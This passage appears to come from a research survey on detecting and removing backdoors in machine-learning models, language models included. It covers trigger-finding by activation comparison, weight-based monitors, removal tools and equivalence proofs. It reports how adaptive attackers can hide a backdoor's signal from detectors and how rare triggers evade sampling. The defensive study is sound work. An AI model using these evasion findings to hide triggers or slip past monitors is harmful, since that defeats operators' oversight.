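Some prediction tasks allow a similar trick. Suppose a model predicts house prices from n measurements, and real prices are close to a linear function of them. To price a particular house, the user picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the house's measurements, gets the model's predictions for those points, and extrapolates from them to the house's price. The user repeats this and takes the median. Each point is chosen so that, on its own, it is a typical random input. A model that is accurate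 on nearly all inputs will therefore usually be right about both points, even if its prediction for the house itself is wrong.

Extending the line magnifies errors, so to keep the final error below δ, the basic method needs the model's ordinary predictions to be within δ/(20n) of the truth, where n is the number of measurements. With 50 measurements and a permitted error of $1,000, those predictions must be within a dollar of the truth. A refined version works with less accurate predictions if the noise in the real data is harmless. The number of requests does not grow with n, while the number of examples needed to train a new linear model grows at least in proportion to n.

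Similar guarantees exist for polynomial functions and for some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. The only assumption about the model is that it is accurate, which the user can check on fresh examples. The assumption that the task has a simple structure is harder to justify. Real prices may be nearly linear, but nobody has shown that good answers to everyday prompts have any such structure, so these guarantees do not yet apply to chatbots. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* presents the guarantees as preliminary evidence that the idea could lead to practical defences.

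Practical removal tools come without such guarantees, and their results vary. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) describes OrthoPurify, which cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 0% in an image-captioning model while a standard measure of caption quality fell only from 127.6 to 126.7. In an extreme test where all the training data were poisoned, caption quality had already fallen to 52.3, and OrthoPurify raised it only to 72.5.

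*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports much less success in removing a backdoor from the part of an AI search agent that finds documents. The researchers retrained this component on 27,500 clean examples, in some tests after deleting 30% of its weights, but the trigger still lowered the agent's scores by 23 to 30 points on two sets of questions. They also tried a method designed for image models, in which they planted a second backdoor and then trained it away. The second backdoor disappeared, but the researchers concluded that the method would need further work to be effective for search.

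Retraining cannot remove every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, using one extra layer, so that it behaves exactly as before and the usual gradient-based training doesn't change it. A user would notice that such a model had stopped learning and would find this suspicious, but a less extreme version might let the model learn new tasks while protecting the backdoor.

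### Comparing activity inside two models

A tester with the weights can also look at a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean:

1. They train a copy of the clean model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's.
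2. They run both models on a wider set of prompts.
3. They rank the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without its backdoor. The two models should then differ most where the backdoor is active.

The method can find a trigger that is missing from the test prompts, because related prompts often stand out too. Haselhorst and colleagues trained one model to quote Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each. Neutral prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and expressions of obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7. An auditor who saw both near the top could guess the trigger.

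They tested eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other developers. They scored the rankings so that 1 means the most relevant groups come first. Scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. In all eight models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

These results do not give a false-alarm rate for whole models. Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, so a person has to decide whether that means anything. The same language model wrote the prompts and judged which were relevant. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to some of the triggers.

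Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows about it. While training the Harry Potter backdoor, they added a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. In one version the penalty applied only to prompts that resembled the trigger, and in the other it also applied to ordinary instructions.

| Strength of penalty | Similar prompts: backdoor works | Similar prompts: rank of "Harry Potter" | Both kinds: backdoor works | Both kinds: rank of "Harry Potter" |
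|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor is too optimistic for many purposes. At a strength of 10 with both kinds of prompt, the group fell to 31st place, beyond a ten-item shortlist, and the backdoor still worked almost half the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 96% of the time. That model's backdoor also fired on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which could expose it. The researchers acknowledge that they ran this test on only one backdoor.

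The method is weakest against the triggers that sampling also misses. A random string has no related prompts, so Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect to find such a trigger unless the test set contains it. They mention another scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, which tries to make a model repeat poisoned training examples it has memorised. This could recover an arbitrary string, but they found only weak signs of memorisation when they ran it on one of their own backdoored models. They tested only suspect models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and they warn that a clean result is "not a proof of absence".

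For an update, the incumbent would be the obvious model to use as the clean one, unless it already contained the same backdoor.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

Monitoring a model in use doesn't require guessing the trigger, because the attacker eventually sends it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether a new answer depends on the same weights as answers the operator already trusts.

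The monitor makes many copies of the model, each with small random changes to its weights. For each copy, it measures how much less likely the model's original answer to the new input has become, and how much less likely the correct answers to a set of trusted inputs have become. If the model handles the new input normally, the two measurements should be correlated across the copies. A backdoor has to work without disturbing normal answers, so it tends to depend on weights that matter little to them, and the correlation is low when the new input triggers it.

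Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with up to seven types of backdoor and four datasets. A defence's rating rose when it blocked attacks and fell when it reduced accuracy, and a defence that did nothing scored 0.5. With 5% of the training data poisoned, their best monitor that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, which is closer to what a careful attacker would use, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

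In every reported test on language models, the monitor had at least a 98% chance of rating a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. One model misbehaved only when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. For that model, the chance was 98% with the monitor and 76% with the best of four activation-based detectors.

The monitor perfectly separated triggered from normal inputs in another model, which had learned to disguise its activations. But the attacker in that test was trying to deceive detectors that look at activations. Keenan and colleagues did not test an attacker who trained a backdoor to depend on the same weights as normal answers, so their tests don't establish how well the monitor would resist one.

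Rare triggers cause a different problem here, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Keenan and colleagues suggest that an operator could set the alarm to go off on, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. If one request in a million contained the trigger, there would be about 50,000 false alarms for each real one. Keenan and colleagues recommend using the monitor alongside other methods, and as a second stage after another detector, partly because the monitor needs much more computing.

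### Proofs that cover every input in a region

Equivalence proofs for ordinary programs cover all inputs, so they don't rely on sampling. Researchers are developing similar proofs for neural networks, mainly to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. These proofs usually aim to bound how much the two networks' outputs can differ for any input in a region, such as all images in which no pixel differs from a given image by more than ε.

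*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows how such a bound can transfer a guarantee from one network to another. Suppose no output of the two networks differs by more than τ anywhere in the region. The lead of the top answer over its nearest rival can then differ by at most 2τ. If

smallest lead in the first network > 2τ

both networks give the same answer throughout the region. For example, if the outputs differ by at most 0.1 and the first network's top answer always leads by at least 0.3, no input in the region can change the decision. This covers a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs as well as one that occurs once in a trillion, provided it lies inside the region.

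A proof that covers only changes of up to ε in each pixel's brightness often doesn't cover triggers. For example, a small white sticker in the corner of a dark photograph changes a few pixels by far more than ε. Proofs about text are harder still, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and a useful proof would have to deal with enormous numbers of them together.

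Checking even one region can take a lot of computation. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), on proving two networks equivalent, cites a result by Sälzer and Lange that a basic verification problem is NP-complete even for the simplest networks, which means no known method solves every case quickly. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to reduce the work of verifying a compressed network by reusing parts of the original network's proof. This worked better when compression rounded the weights than when it removed some of them, and according to the paper, overall performance "may not be satisfactory".

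*SimCert* (2026) aims to provide a probabilistic certificate of similarity. If the probability refers to how often inputs produce different behavior, a sufficiently rare trigger can still fall within the permitted error.

A sound verifier would never certify that a model with a signature-locked backdoor is equivalent to the original, because the claim would be false. The verifier might not be able to produce an input that shows the difference, but a developer could still refuse to release any update that lacks a proof of equivalence. This policy could also block updates that have no backdoor, because the verifier may fail to prove them equivalent.

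For the simple networks in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' white-box theorem, no efficient verifier can certify that small changes to an input would never flip an honest network's answer. Such a verifier would have to reject the backdoored version, where a small change can flip the answer for every input. It could then tell the two networks apart, which the theorem rules out for any efficient program.
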